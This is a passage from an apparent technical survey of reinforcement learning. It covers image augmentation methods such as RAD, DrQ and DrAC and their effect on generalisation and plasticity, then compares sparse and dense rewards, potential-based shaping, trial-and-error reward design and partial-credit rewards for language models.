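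Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, state the claim exactly. An alteration f preserves the problem if

Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a)

for every state s, action a and setting ν. Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and ν gives the details of the alteration, such as how far to shift the image. An agent can merge such copies without losing return, as it can with bisimilar states, but here the designer asserts the match instead of calculating it.

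### Eight boards in one

Imagine a game on a square board with 10,000 possible states, in which the player moves a piece up, down, left or right. A table with one move per state needs 2 bits per entry, or 20,000 bits. A square has eight symmetries: four rotations, each with or without a reflection. If the rules and rewards respect all eight, the table needs only one entry for each group of eight boards. That leaves about 1,250 entries, or 2,500 bits. (The count is approximate because some boards are their own mirror images.)

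The Occam bound on the generalisation gap grows with the square root of the description length, so making the description 8 times shorter shrinks the bound by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. With 20,000 independent training games and δ = 0.05, it falls from 0.59 to 0.21. As with any choice of language, the designer has to pick the symmetries before seeing the data. The bound also limits only the gap. If the symmetries are false, there may be no good policy among the short tables, and the agent will do equally badly on old and new boards.

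The short table works only if the moves turn with the board. When the goal is to the right of the piece, the correct move is right, but on the mirrored board it is left. The policy therefore has to be equivariant:

π(g·a | g·s) = π(a | s)

where g is a symmetry, g·s is the transformed board and g·a is the matching move. Invariance would instead require π(a | g·s) = π(a | s), the same move on both boards, which is wrong on one of them. The expected return is the same on both boards, so the value function should be invariant even though the policy should not.

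In the coin game, "always go right" ignores the screen, so shifting, tinting or otherwise altering the picture can't rule it out. Mirroring the levels and the actions together would rule it out, because the coin is then at the left-hand end and the agent has to go left. "Move towards the coin" still works in mirrored levels. The memorised table can still work under small shifts if it identifies each level by the shade of a background tile, but random tinting would break it.

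### Altered inputs and averaged targets

The simplest method alters the images in each training batch and leaves the algorithm unchanged. Laskin, Lee and colleagues called this method RAD in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) and tried ten alterations, including shifts, crops, flips, rotations, blanked-out patches and colour changes. Agents often receive several consecutive frames at once so they can judge speed. RAD alters all these frames in the same way, because shifting each one differently would make a still object appear to move.

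On six simulated control tasks, SAC learning from images averaged 218 points out of 1,000 after 500,000 steps. With RAD it averaged 898, almost matching the 902 of an agent that received exact joint positions and speeds instead of images. Of the augmentations compared on a walking robot, cropping helped most. A crop both moves the picture and hides its edges, so Laskin and colleagues tested the two effects separately and found that the benefit came from moving the picture, while hiding the edges did little.

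Kostrikov and colleagues developed a related method, DrQ, at the same time. It shifts each 84 × 84 image by up to 4 pixels in each direction, which gives 81 versions of every observation. It also averages the critic's target over K shifted copies of the next image:

y = r + γ · (1/K) Σ Q(f(s′, νₖ), aₖ)

where the policy chooses each aₖ after seeing the k-th copy. Suppose that the critic values two copies of the same image at 4.6 and 5.4. If shifts really don't matter, the difference is pure error, and averaging removes some of it. DrQ averages the critic's loss over M copies of the current image as well. Kostrikov and colleagues used K = M = 2, and with K = M = 1, DrQ is essentially RAD. Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on a running robot, where the standard deviation of the targets across shifts was 0.32 with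 RAD and 0.23 with DrQ.

Kostrikov and colleagues also trained SAC with image encoders of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. Agents with larger encoders did worse without shifts, but all the encoders did about equally well once shifts were added. They took this as a sign that shifts reduce overfitting. But the agents were tested on the tasks they had trained on, so the larger encoders may instead have been harder to train.

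Laskin and colleagues tested agents on new levels of three Procgen games. In BigFish, an agent trained on 200 levels scored 4.3 on new levels without augmentation and 6.7 with random crops. An agent trained with crops on only 100 levels still scored 5.4. In Jumper, no augmentation helped an agent trained on 200 levels. New Jumper levels have different maps, and altering images of old maps doesn't produce new maps.

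### Why altered images distort the policy update

The Procgen agents used PPO, which collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then updates the policy several times on that batch. To correct for the growing difference between the old and new policies, PPO weights each recorded action by

w = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

and gives the policy no incentive to push w outside a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Before the first update the two policies are identical, so every weight is 1.

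Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that altered images break this correction. Suppose an agent goes right with probability 0.5 on the real screen but would do so with probability 0.1 on a tinted copy. If the numerator uses the probability from the tinted copy, the weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 before the policy has changed. The update then has a fifth of its proper strength if going right turned out better than expected. If it turned out worse, PPO ignores the example because the weight is already below the permitted range.

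Using the tinted copy in the denominator as well would make the first weight 1 again, but the estimate would still be wrong because the agent chose its action after seeing the real screen. The error disappears once the policy responds to both screens in the same way, which the augmentation was meant to teach it.

Raileanu and colleagues' solution, DrAC, uses only real screens in the PPO update and puts the altered ones into two separate penalties:

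G_π = D(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|f(s, ν)))

G_V = [V(s) − V(f(s, ν))]²

The agent then maximises the PPO objective minus α(G_π + G_V), with α = 0.1. The first penalty, G_π, is the KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities for the two screens, which is 0.51 nats in the example above if there are only two actions. The probabilities for the real screen are a fixed target, and the penalty pulls those for the altered screen towards them. The bias is soft, so the agent can still respond to the altered detail if doing so earns enough reward.

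The agents were trained on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, with ten runs per game. The table gives average scores on new levels as a percentage of PPO's score without augmentation.

| Method | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| PPO | 100 |
| RAD, best alteration for each game | 131 |
| DrAC, best alteration for each game | 138 |
| DrAC, policy penalty only | 127 |
| DrAC, value penalty only | 115 |
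| DrAC, random choice of alteration | 103 |
| DrAC, crops in every game | 133 |
| DrAC, alteration chosen during training | 140 |

Most of these scores have standard deviations of 7 to 11 points, so the difference between RAD and DrAC with the best alteration is modest. The scores in those two rows are also somewhat inflated, because Raileanu and colleagues used the test levels to decide which alteration was best. The last row avoids this problem by using a bandit algorithm, which picks the alteration with the best recent training returns and occasionally tries the others. RAD with the same selection method scored 126, so the consistency penalties seem to help.

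Igl and colleagues' information-bottleneck agent, IBAC-SNI, averaged only 103 across the 16 games, despite its good results on CoinRun.

### Clean targets and flat values

A critic learns from its own estimates, so if an altered image confuses it, the error can spread through its targets. SVEA, a method from 2021, therefore applies strong alterations only to the current image and leaves them out of the target. With equal weights, the critic's loss is

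½ [Q(s, a) − y]² + ½ [Q(f(s, ν), a) − y]²

where y comes from the next image without the strong alteration. A bad estimate for an altered image can then increase the loss without also corrupting the answer that the critic is supposed to learn.

This design was originally chosen because strong alterations were expected to make the targets noisy. Hu and colleagues found that altering colours in the target images with a randomly generated filter barely increased the noise but made the critic's estimates much more biased. There are infinitely many random filters but only a limited number of small shifts, so the critic needs more training before it treats all the filtered images alike, and giving it more updates helped.

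Hu and colleagues also adapted tangent propagation, a technique from 1991 for image recognition. Let τ be the size of an alteration, such as a shift in pixels. If the alteration doesn't matter, the critic's estimate should stay flat as τ changes:

∂Q(f_τ(s), a) / ∂τ = 0

The image itself may not have a convenient derivative, so they approximate its change with a small step δτ:

∂Q/∂τ ≈ [∂Q / ∂f_τ(s)] · [f_(τ+δτ)(s) − f_τ(s)] / δτ

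If a one-pixel shift raises the estimate by 0.3, the slope is about 0.3 per pixel, and the penalty pushes it towards zero. A zero slope at the original image keeps the estimate nearly constant only for very small shifts, so the penalty is also applied to images that have already been shifted.

Their full method combines this penalty with averaged targets and a KL penalty on the policy. They trained agents on five control tasks with plain backgrounds and tested them with distracting videos behind the robot. The full method's average return was 547, compared with 475 for SVEA. It did better on all five tasks, though the results overlapped, with five runs each. It is also unclear how much tangent propagation contributed. On the running robot, adding it to the other components reduced the standard deviation of the critic's loss from 0.32 to 0.28 but did not change the standard deviation of the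 targets.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Augmentation is still standard for agents that learn from images. *Now You See That*, a 2026 paper on humanoid robots that walk using raw camera images, describes it as "a fundamental technique". *Merging and Disentangling Views in Visual Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) uses a method called SADA, which gives altered images to both the actor and the critic but computes all learning targets from unaltered ones.

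That recipe came from small networks trained from scratch. In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) tested augmentation on vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They trained two of these models further with PPO on ten simulated tabletop tasks, blending the training images with random photographs. They tested the models on 1,662 variations with unfamiliar textures, lighting, layouts, camera positions or image noise. The table shows average success rates.

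| Which part saw altered images | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| Actor and critic | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Actor only | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| Critic only | 81.7% | 66.0% |

Grooten and Vanschoren stopped three of the four failing runs early. The collapse fits the problem Raileanu and colleagues had described. Altered images made the actor's responses vary widely, so PPO clipped a large share of the updates.

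The benefit of augmenting only the critic is less certain. Random shifts raised GR00T's success rate to 76.0%, although blended photographs had not helped it. But each setting had only one training run. On the tests with new camera positions and image noise, where π0.5 gained most, the version without augmentation led for much of training, by as much as 12 points two-thirds of the way through.

The explanation for the gain is also incomplete. The pretrained vision network was frozen and the actor was trained only on clean images, so augmentation could affect the policy only through the critic's evaluations of actions. Grooten and Vanschoren argue that training the critic on altered images makes these evaluations more robust. That could improve the policy overall, but it doesn't obviously explain why blending in photographs helped most with image noise and shifting images helped most with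 new camera positions, when the actor was trained on neither.

An actor can learn invariance from altered images if they stay out of PPO's main update. *What to Ignore, What to React* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) added a KL penalty on differences between a model's responses to a scene and to a copy with another background and no distracting objects. This is close to DrAC's policy penalty. On a simulated pick-and-place task, the added penalty raised π0.5's average success under unfamiliar conditions from 46% to 59%. Success under new lighting rose from 29% to 45%, although the copies had not varied the lighting. The tasks differ from Grooten and Vanschoren's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that their rule against augmenting the actor applies to using altered images in the main update, not to teaching the actor invariance.

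Evidence from physical robots also suggests that augmentation helps, though the policies were trained on recorded datasets. In *Augmentron*, Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026) replaced half the real data for three manipulation tasks with altered copies that stayed consistent across camera views and over time. Success improved when the robots faced unfamiliar objects and work surfaces.

### A simpler function, or a network that can still learn?

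In principle, augmentation simplifies the function a network has to compute, but only after the network has learned to treat augmented copies of an image alike. Until then, it has more images to fit. *DeGuV* (2025) notes that augmentation enlarges the set of states, complicates training and increases the experience agents need. Yet RAD and DrQ made agents learn much faster, even on tasks with no new levels.

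*Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) attributes the benefit of augmentation to preserving plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning from new data. Early in training, a critic learns from scarce data and from its own poor estimates, and fitting these can leave it unable to adapt later. A known remedy is to periodically reset the network's last few layers while keeping the stored experience. If augmentation works by preserving plasticity, resets should help much less when augmentation is already used.

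Their results on simulated control tasks roughly matched this. Resets improved performance considerably without random shifts, but helped only slightly or did harm when shifts were used. Shifts alone also worked better than resets alone, and on a running-cheetah task they beat weight decay, layer normalisation and several other interventions.

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues gave agents a frozen vision network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Random shifts still greatly sped up learning, although they could no longer improve the visual representation. This weakens the idea that augmentation helps mainly by improving that representation. *VIGOR* (2026) describes frozen encoders as a way to get visual robustness without augmentation, but in Ma and colleagues' tests they did not replace augmentation's effect on learning speed.

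Augmentation seems to matter most for the critic. With shifts, the share of the critic's units that were active returned almost to the level of a new network, while in the actor and the encoder this share changed in much the same way with or without shifts. Restoring the critic's plasticity directly also helped agents that had trained without augmentation. When Ma and colleagues turned augmentation off after the critic had recovered, agents performed no worse, but turning it on late could not rescue an agent that had trained without it.

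On this account, plasticity is most fragile early in training, so an agent should be able to learn more intensively from its stored experience later. Ma and colleagues started with one update every two steps and switched to two updates per step once the critic's share of active units had levelled off. On a four-legged running task, this schedule gave an average return of 784, compared with 579 for the low rate throughout and 417 for the high rate.

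These experiments explain faster learning better than generalisation, because the agents were tested on their training tasks. When augmentation was turned off, a policy could have started to rely on exact pixel positions again without losing any return. The share of active units is also an imperfect measure of plasticity, particularly in convolutional networks, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

Loss of plasticity may also overlap with overfitting. In one test, Ma and colleagues made agents perform 100,000 updates on their first 2,000 recorded transitions. This slowed later learning badly without augmentation and much less with it. The agents both overfit their early experience and lost the ability to learn, so the result does not separate the two effects.

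Data augmentation can help even when the invariance it assumes is not strictly true. Laskin and colleagues trained some agents on joint positions and speeds instead of images, and multiplied these readings by a random factor. This assumes that the same action suits the original and scaled readings, but a robot moving faster generally needs a different action. Average returns still rose on all six tasks, for example from 4,036 to 4,554 for a running cheetah and from −383 to 806 for a walker. Each task had only four runs and the results varied widely, but the gains are hard to explain by true symmetries alone.

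For new levels, there is better evidence that the agent learns the invariance itself. Raileanu and colleagues changed the background of Procgen screens and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, averaged 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for DrAC with the augmentation chosen during training. By this measure, the policies trained with augmentation were simpler, since they used less irrelevant information.

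How much data augmentation helps depends on the choice of alteration. DrAC scored 33% above PPO with crops, but only 3% above it with a randomly chosen alteration. A general preference for short policies would not favour ignoring shifts over ignoring, say, the position of the coin, so the designer has to supply the preference for ignoring shifts by choosing the alteration.

### When the assumed invariance is false

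Suppose a game shows either a red object or an otherwise identical blue one, with equal probability. The agent gains 1 point for touching a red object and loses 1 point for touching a blue one. An agent that can distinguish the colours can touch only the red objects and average 0.5 points. If training makes the agent respond identically to both colours, it averages zero however often it touches them. Its generalisation gap is also zero, so comparing training and test scores would not reveal the mistake.

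Laskin and colleagues' results seem to include real cases of this. In BigFish with 200 training levels, random colour changes cut the score on new levels from 4.3 to 1.5. In StarPilot, a random filter cut it from 20.3 to 11.0. But when Raileanu and colleagues used the same kind of filter in StarPilot with DrAC, their agent did at least as well as PPO, so much of the drop in RAD's score there probably came from its distorted policy update. DrAC's softer penalty may also have let the agent keep using colour where it mattered.

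Colour changes can be the best choice when colour is irrelevant. When Laskin and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 500 levels with half of the game's visual themes and tested them on the other half, colour changes helped more than crops. Raileanu and colleagues also found colour changes best for Ninja, Climber and Miner, although Miner seems very different from the other two games.

Flips and rotations are riskier because the correct action often changes with the picture. Raileanu and colleagues give the example that flipping the screen swaps the rewards for going left and right. Flipping was still the best of their eight alterations for BossFight, but the agent scored 7.5, no better than PPO's 7.7. Rotation was best for CaveFlyer, where the score rose from 5.1 to 6.3. The player in that game turns and accelerates a spaceship relative to the direction it faces, so rotating the screen may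 leave the correct action unchanged.

One way to avoid false invariances is to alter only the parts of an image that don't matter to the task. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) describes TLDA, a method that treats pixels as relevant if small changes to them strongly affect the network's output. This leaves unaltered whatever the agent already relies on, including features that are irrelevant to the task. If an agent timed its jumps by the clock in *Sonic*, TLDA would class the clock as relevant and leave it unchanged.

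Peng and colleagues instead specify which changes should affect the agent's actions. Besides an invariance penalty for responding to a new background, they add a capped reward for responding differently when the target object moves. The reward pushes against simplicity because it makes the policy use more information about the target. On its own, it raised π0.5's average success rate by less than 2 percentage points and slightly lowered success with unfamiliar target positions. Adding it to the invariance penalty raised the average from 59% to 63%.

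Both terms rely on the simulator. Peng and colleagues replace the background using the simulator's record of which pixels belong to the robot, the target and the plate. They produce the copies with a moved target by changing its position in the simulator and rendering the scene again. On a real robot, a separate vision model would have to identify the pixels to keep. If it missed the target, the altered copy would show background in its place, and the invariance penalty would train the robot to act the same whether or not the target was there.

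## Are sparse rewards simpler objectives, and do they generalise better?

Weight penalties, bottlenecks and altered images all change how an agent learns from a given reward. A designer can also simplify the reward itself by making it sparse, giving 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), quote Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, which advises that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". By that standard, a designer who wants an agent to collect coins should reward it for collecting a coin, not for each metre it travels towards one. One reason to follow this advice is that a sparse reward is sometimes, though not always, a simpler objective. Another is that agents trained on sparse rewards may cope better with new situations, though few experiments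 have tested this.

### What counts as sparse

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, put a number on sparsity. They treat the environment as a network of states joined by transitions and define

reward density = (transitions that earn more than the base reward) / (all transitions)

The base reward is the reward that most transitions earn, usually zero. A reward is sparse if its density is above zero but far below 1. This definition has no cut-off, so it can be used to rank tasks by sparsity but not to divide them into sparse and non-sparse. Subtracting 0.05 from every reward also shifts the base reward, so the density stays the same even though no transition then earns zero.

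Reward density is a poor guide to how hard a task is. In one small maze, 3 of the 101 transitions lead to the goal, a density of 2.97%. Molinghen and Lenaerts blocked up to four unrewarded transitions, raising the density to as much as 3.09%. An agent moving at random then reached the goal less often, presumably because some of the blocked transitions had been useful for getting there.

Even at the same density, the timing of rewards can matter a great deal. In another test by Molinghen and Lenaerts, several agents had to cross two laser beams to reach the exits, and each could cross safely only while a teammate blocked the beam. Crossing a beam originally earned nothing, although no agent could finish without it. They added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam, and delayed it by zero to four steps. The density was the same in all five versions, but the agents learned better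 policies when the reward came sooner. On a harder map with no reward for crossing, two methods designed to discover useful subgoals did no better than an ordinary method.

### Sparse is not the same as short

In a grid of 100 cells where exactly one earns a reward, identifying that cell takes log₂ 100, or about 7 bits, because there are only 100 choices. Identifying ten arbitrary rewarded cells takes about 44 bits. If every cell has its own arbitrary 8-bit reward, the table takes 800 bits. When rewarded cells have no pattern, having fewer of them makes the description shorter, and some methods for inferring rewards from behaviour favour sparse rewards for this reason.

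Most dense rewards that people write have a pattern. "Minus the distance to the goal" gives a non-zero reward in 99 of the 100 cells, but describing it takes only 7 bits for the goal and a fixed formula for distance. Sparse rewards can have long descriptions, as in the earlier example of the thousand hand-written tests.

Two short rewards with the same goal can define different tasks. Suppose the goal is in the bottom row of a ten-by-ten grid, and the agent starts in the cell beside it, on the other side of a wall nine cells high. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal, ignoring walls, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the agent stands still forever, it loses 1 point per step, for a discounted total of 20. Walking round the wall takes 19 steps and has a discounted loss of about 67, because the agent first has to move away from the goal. The best policy under this reward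 is therefore to stand still. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the best policy is to walk round the wall.

### Dense rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Distance can guide the agent safely if it enters the reward in a different way. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a designer can add rewards of a certain form without changing which policies are best. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. Each move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

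γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof adds up these extra rewards along any route s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This assumes that Φ is bounded, that γ is below 1, and that Φ is zero wherever an episode can end. The extra rewards therefore change every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

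For example, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. An agent that starts five cells away collects 5 points in extra rewards, whichever route it takes. The agent behind the wall collects 1 point whether it stands still or walks round, so only the reward at the goal determines which choice is better.

Less carefully designed bonuses can change the task. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping away. With γ = 0.99, stepping forwards and back forever earns a discounted total of about 50 points, while walking five steps straight to the goal earns about 6, including 1 for arriving.

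A potential function can contain anything from a rough hint to a complete solution. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), describe the extreme case, where Φ is the value of each state under the best policy. The expected reward for an action is then

Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

where the stars mean that the agent acts optimally afterwards. This is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so an agent that looks only one step ahead already behaves perfectly. But the designer has to solve the task before writing down this reward, and almost every state needs its own number. The complexity has moved from the policy into the reward.

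Devidze and colleagues look for a compromise between sparse and dense rewards, because sparse rewards are easier for people to read and check. Their method, ExpRD, lets the designer limit how many states other than the goal carry a reward. Within that limit, it searches for the reward that makes the best actions stand out most clearly to agents with various planning horizons. It also requires every best policy under the new reward to be a best policy under the original.

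One test of ExpRD used a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. A hand-made reward on five extra cells led the agent to a worse policy, even though the reward was sparse. ExpRD fixed the problem using the same five cells, and did about as well with three cells it selected. In another task, the agent had to pick up a key before going to the goal. It failed to learn from the original reward but learned well from ExpRD's, which included a large reward for picking up the key. Each test measured learning speed on a fixed task, so the results don't show how the policies would do elsewhere.

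### Designing rewards by trial and error

Most designers seem to adjust their rewards by hand until training works. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward.

Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a grid called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The score itself corresponds to a reward of 0 whenever the agent is hungry and 1 whenever it isn't.

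Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions, after discarding some that obviously described a different task. For each one they trained ten agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action in every state. They ranked the reward functions by the agents' total score, then changed one training setting and ranked them again. The two rankings were nearly unrelated. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the correlation was 0.07 when they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate.

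Some of that disagreement must be noise, since ten agents per reward is not many, but the largest differences held up in 1,000 further runs. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. The average total score was between 5,000 and 20,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions written by people, and the reward functions' rankings under different algorithms were mostly unrelated. For two of the four, PPO and A2C, the best reward was just the score.

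The people who wrote those rewards were 30 researchers and students with experience of reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain score, but 97% of the participants changed it anyway. Two things went wrong:

- 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. In at least one layout of food and water, the best policy under that reward was not the best for the real score.
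- 68% overfitted their reward to their algorithm or its settings. This figure covers only the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts. For 15 of them, a reward they had rejected did clearly better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms.

The overfitting test is fairly easy to fail, because participants tried about four rewards on average and failed if any rejected one beat their final choice under any of the three algorithms. Still, some gaps were very large. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with the algorithm DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

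The rewards that failed to encode the task seem to me the more serious problem, because a better algorithm would only optimise the wrong objective more effectively. They are also evidence about generalisation, since 83% of the submitted rewards were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% were when they were in opposite corners.

One participant set the reward at −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. In the easiest layout of that grid, food is three steps from the water, and the agent has a 73% chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty. In the hardest layout, the trip takes nine steps and the chance falls to 39%, so the best policy under these rewards is to stay hungry near the water. Most participants had chosen their numbers by judging how good each state was, without accounting for how the agent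 adds up rewards over time. The plain score avoids this problem because it defines the task in every layout. However, few real tasks come with such a score, and this evidence is from a single small grid.

### When a different reward works better than the true one

A 2009 study by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto is a good counterexample. They searched for the reward that would earn the highest true score in an earlier version of Hungry Thirsty. According to Booth and colleagues, the best reward they found gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. A hungry agent therefore got a slightly better reward after drinking, though drinking adds nothing to the true score by itself.

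An agent that could plan perfectly would gain nothing from this change. A limited agent that has to learn before its time runs out can benefit, because the small improvement draws it to the water before it has discovered that drinking lets it eat. The best reward for such an agent to learn from depends on its limitations as well as on the task.

Sometimes the useful change to a reward is almost trivial. In Booth and colleagues' own experiments with a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward was −0.05 when hungry and 0.5 when fed. This is the plain score on a different scale, and it has the same best policy because every episode has the same length.

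In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) explain how a small penalty per step can speed up learning. They compared two rewards in a corridor of 60 states, one giving 1 for reaching the end and the other subtracting 1 for every step. Both are short to state, and both make the direct route best. If the agent's value estimates start at zero, the goal reward gives it nothing to learn from until it reaches the end by chance. The step penalty lowers its estimates for actions it has tried, so it tries others. According to a 1993 analysis, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states under the goal reward, but only quadratically under the penalty.

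Adding more rewards did not always help. When Sowerby and colleagues gave the same reward at every third state along the corridor, the agent learned more slowly than with no intermediate rewards. Rewards that increased towards the goal made it learn faster. With a different reward in every state, a carefully chosen set worked well, while another with the same best policy worked much worse. In the second set, the best action and the alternative had almost the same value, so small errors in the agent's estimates could reverse their order.

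### How much an agent can learn from success or failure

If an agent finds out only whether an episode succeeded, the signal carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is the probability of success. The maximum is 1 bit, when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1% it is about 0.08 bits, and at 0.1% about 0.01 bits. If success signals were the only source of information and the success rate stayed at 1%, it would take at least 740 episodes to single out a 60-bit policy such as "move towards the coin". Real agents also learn from their observations, and their success rate usually rises. The signal becomes weak again once success is nearly certain, since a rate of 99% also gives only 0.08 bits. This limit is one reason to ask how much success signals can change a pretrained language model.

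A reward with 256 equally likely values could carry 8 bits per episode. The extra bits are useful only if they relate to the task.

Hindsight relabelling, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets an agent learn more from failures without a denser reward. It applies to agents that receive their goal as an input. If the goal was cell 82 and the agent ended up in cell 37, the episode failed, but it still shows how to reach cell 37, so the algorithm stores a second copy with cell 37 as the goal. This works when there are many related goals and an easy way to check each one. It is less helpful for tasks such as mathematical proofs, where the result of a failed attempt is rarely worth aiming for.

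### Purposeful and accidental success

A sparse reward often leaves more policies tied on reward, so which one the learner adopts depends more on its inductive bias. In the coin game, rewarding only the coin leaves "always go right" tied with "move towards the coin", whereas rewarding every metre travelled to the right would make "always go right" the correct policy.

Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, show how ties of this kind arise when a program answers questions from a table. In their example, a program is asked which nation won the most silver medals, and the answer "USA" earns a reward of 1. But the USA also won the most gold medals and is ranked first in the table, so a program that looks up the nation with the most golds, or the one ranked first, gets the same reward.

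One experiment measured the effect in mazes with 14 hidden traps. The agent could not see the maze and had only a list of directions to the goal, given in reverse order. One agent trained only on routes that followed the directions. Another trained on the same routes plus routes that reached the goal without following the directions. Both succeeded almost 100% of the time in training. On 300 new mazes, the agent trained only on routes that followed the directions reached the goal 92.6% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the other agent.

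The reward was equally sparse for both agents, so reward density cannot explain the gap. The difference came from which successes each agent learned from. Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because it preserves ties, so an accidental success would still have been worth as much as a purposeful one.

To address this, Agarwal and colleagues learned an additional reward that ranks the successful attempts, adjusting it so that the policy trained on it would do well on held-out examples. This raised success on new mazes from 69.8% to 74.5%, closing only about a fifth of the gap. On a set of questions about real tables, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 44.1%, with a third of the gain coming from better exploration. The additional reward for the table questions favoured programs that used more of the names in the question and programs that were shorter, so a preference for simplicity helped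 distinguish purposeful successes from accidental ones.

### All-or-nothing rewards and partial credit in language models

Developers who train language models to reason choose between outcome rewards, which depend only on the final result, and process rewards, which also depend on the intermediate steps. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, helped make outcome rewards standard for mathematics and programming. Its developers used fixed rules to check answers and formatting. For reasoning tasks, they avoided learned reward models of both kinds because a language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Their main concern was the reliability of the reward rather than its sparsity, since a learned model that scores only final answers gives a reward just as sparse as a rule does.

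Five papers from 2026 compare sparse and dense rewards more directly, but all five use "dense" in an unusual sense. Each attempt receives a single score after it ends, and the reward is dense if that score can include partial credit.

Three of the papers report scores for both kinds of reward. Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-SQL*, train a model to turn questions into database queries. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, train one to disprove false mathematical statements. *FLARE* (2026) is about agents that fix problems in software projects.

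| Source | What the test measures | All-or-nothing | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Correct queries on databases from a new source | 65.3% | 62.1% |
| Zouak and colleagues | New false statements disproved | 46% | 49% |
| Zouak and colleagues | True theorems recognised as true | 66% | 33% |
| *FLARE* | Software problems solved, average of four benchmarks | 37.8% | 41.2% |

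**Database queries.** Chen and colleagues' model selects the relevant database columns, then writes the query. The two rewards differ only in how they score the selection. The all-or-nothing reward requires an exact match with the set of columns that has most often led to correct queries. The partial-credit reward measures how much of any successful set the selection covers and subtracts a penalty for columns that appear in no successful set.

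Training with partial credit left the model scoring below the 63.6% it had achieved before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model settled for column selections that were reasonable but incomplete. They also found that, for much of training, column selection produced gradients about twice as large as those from query writing. This may have interfered with learning to write queries, since a single network does both tasks.

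The partial-credit formula also has a loophole. If columns A and B have worked together, and so have C, D and E, selecting all five earns full credit. The formula changed both what counted as a good selection and how often the model earned any reward, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

Zouak and colleagues reward a model for finding counterexamples to false statements, which they made by removing one condition from each of several thousand true theorems. With partial credit, the model can earn 0.25 for satisfying the remaining conditions, 0.65 for making the conclusion false and 0.10 for correct formatting, and it loses 0.30 for giving up. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 for making the conclusion false and −1 for an unreadable answer. It ignores the remaining conditions, so it is a simpler objective as well as a sparser one.

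The two versions did about equally well on new false statements. True theorems have no counterexample, so the model should give up on them, and the all-or-nothing version did so twice as often as the partial-credit version. This is because the partial-credit reward gives 0.35 for a useless example that satisfies every remaining condition and deducts 0.20 for giving up, while the all-or-nothing reward gives zero for both.

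Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit for the conditions. But the all-or-nothing version also removes the penalty for giving up, which alone could have produced much of the effect. The gap nearly disappeared when they asked the model directly whether each theorem was true. The all-or-nothing version then led by only 4 percentage points on average and was behind in one of four runs.

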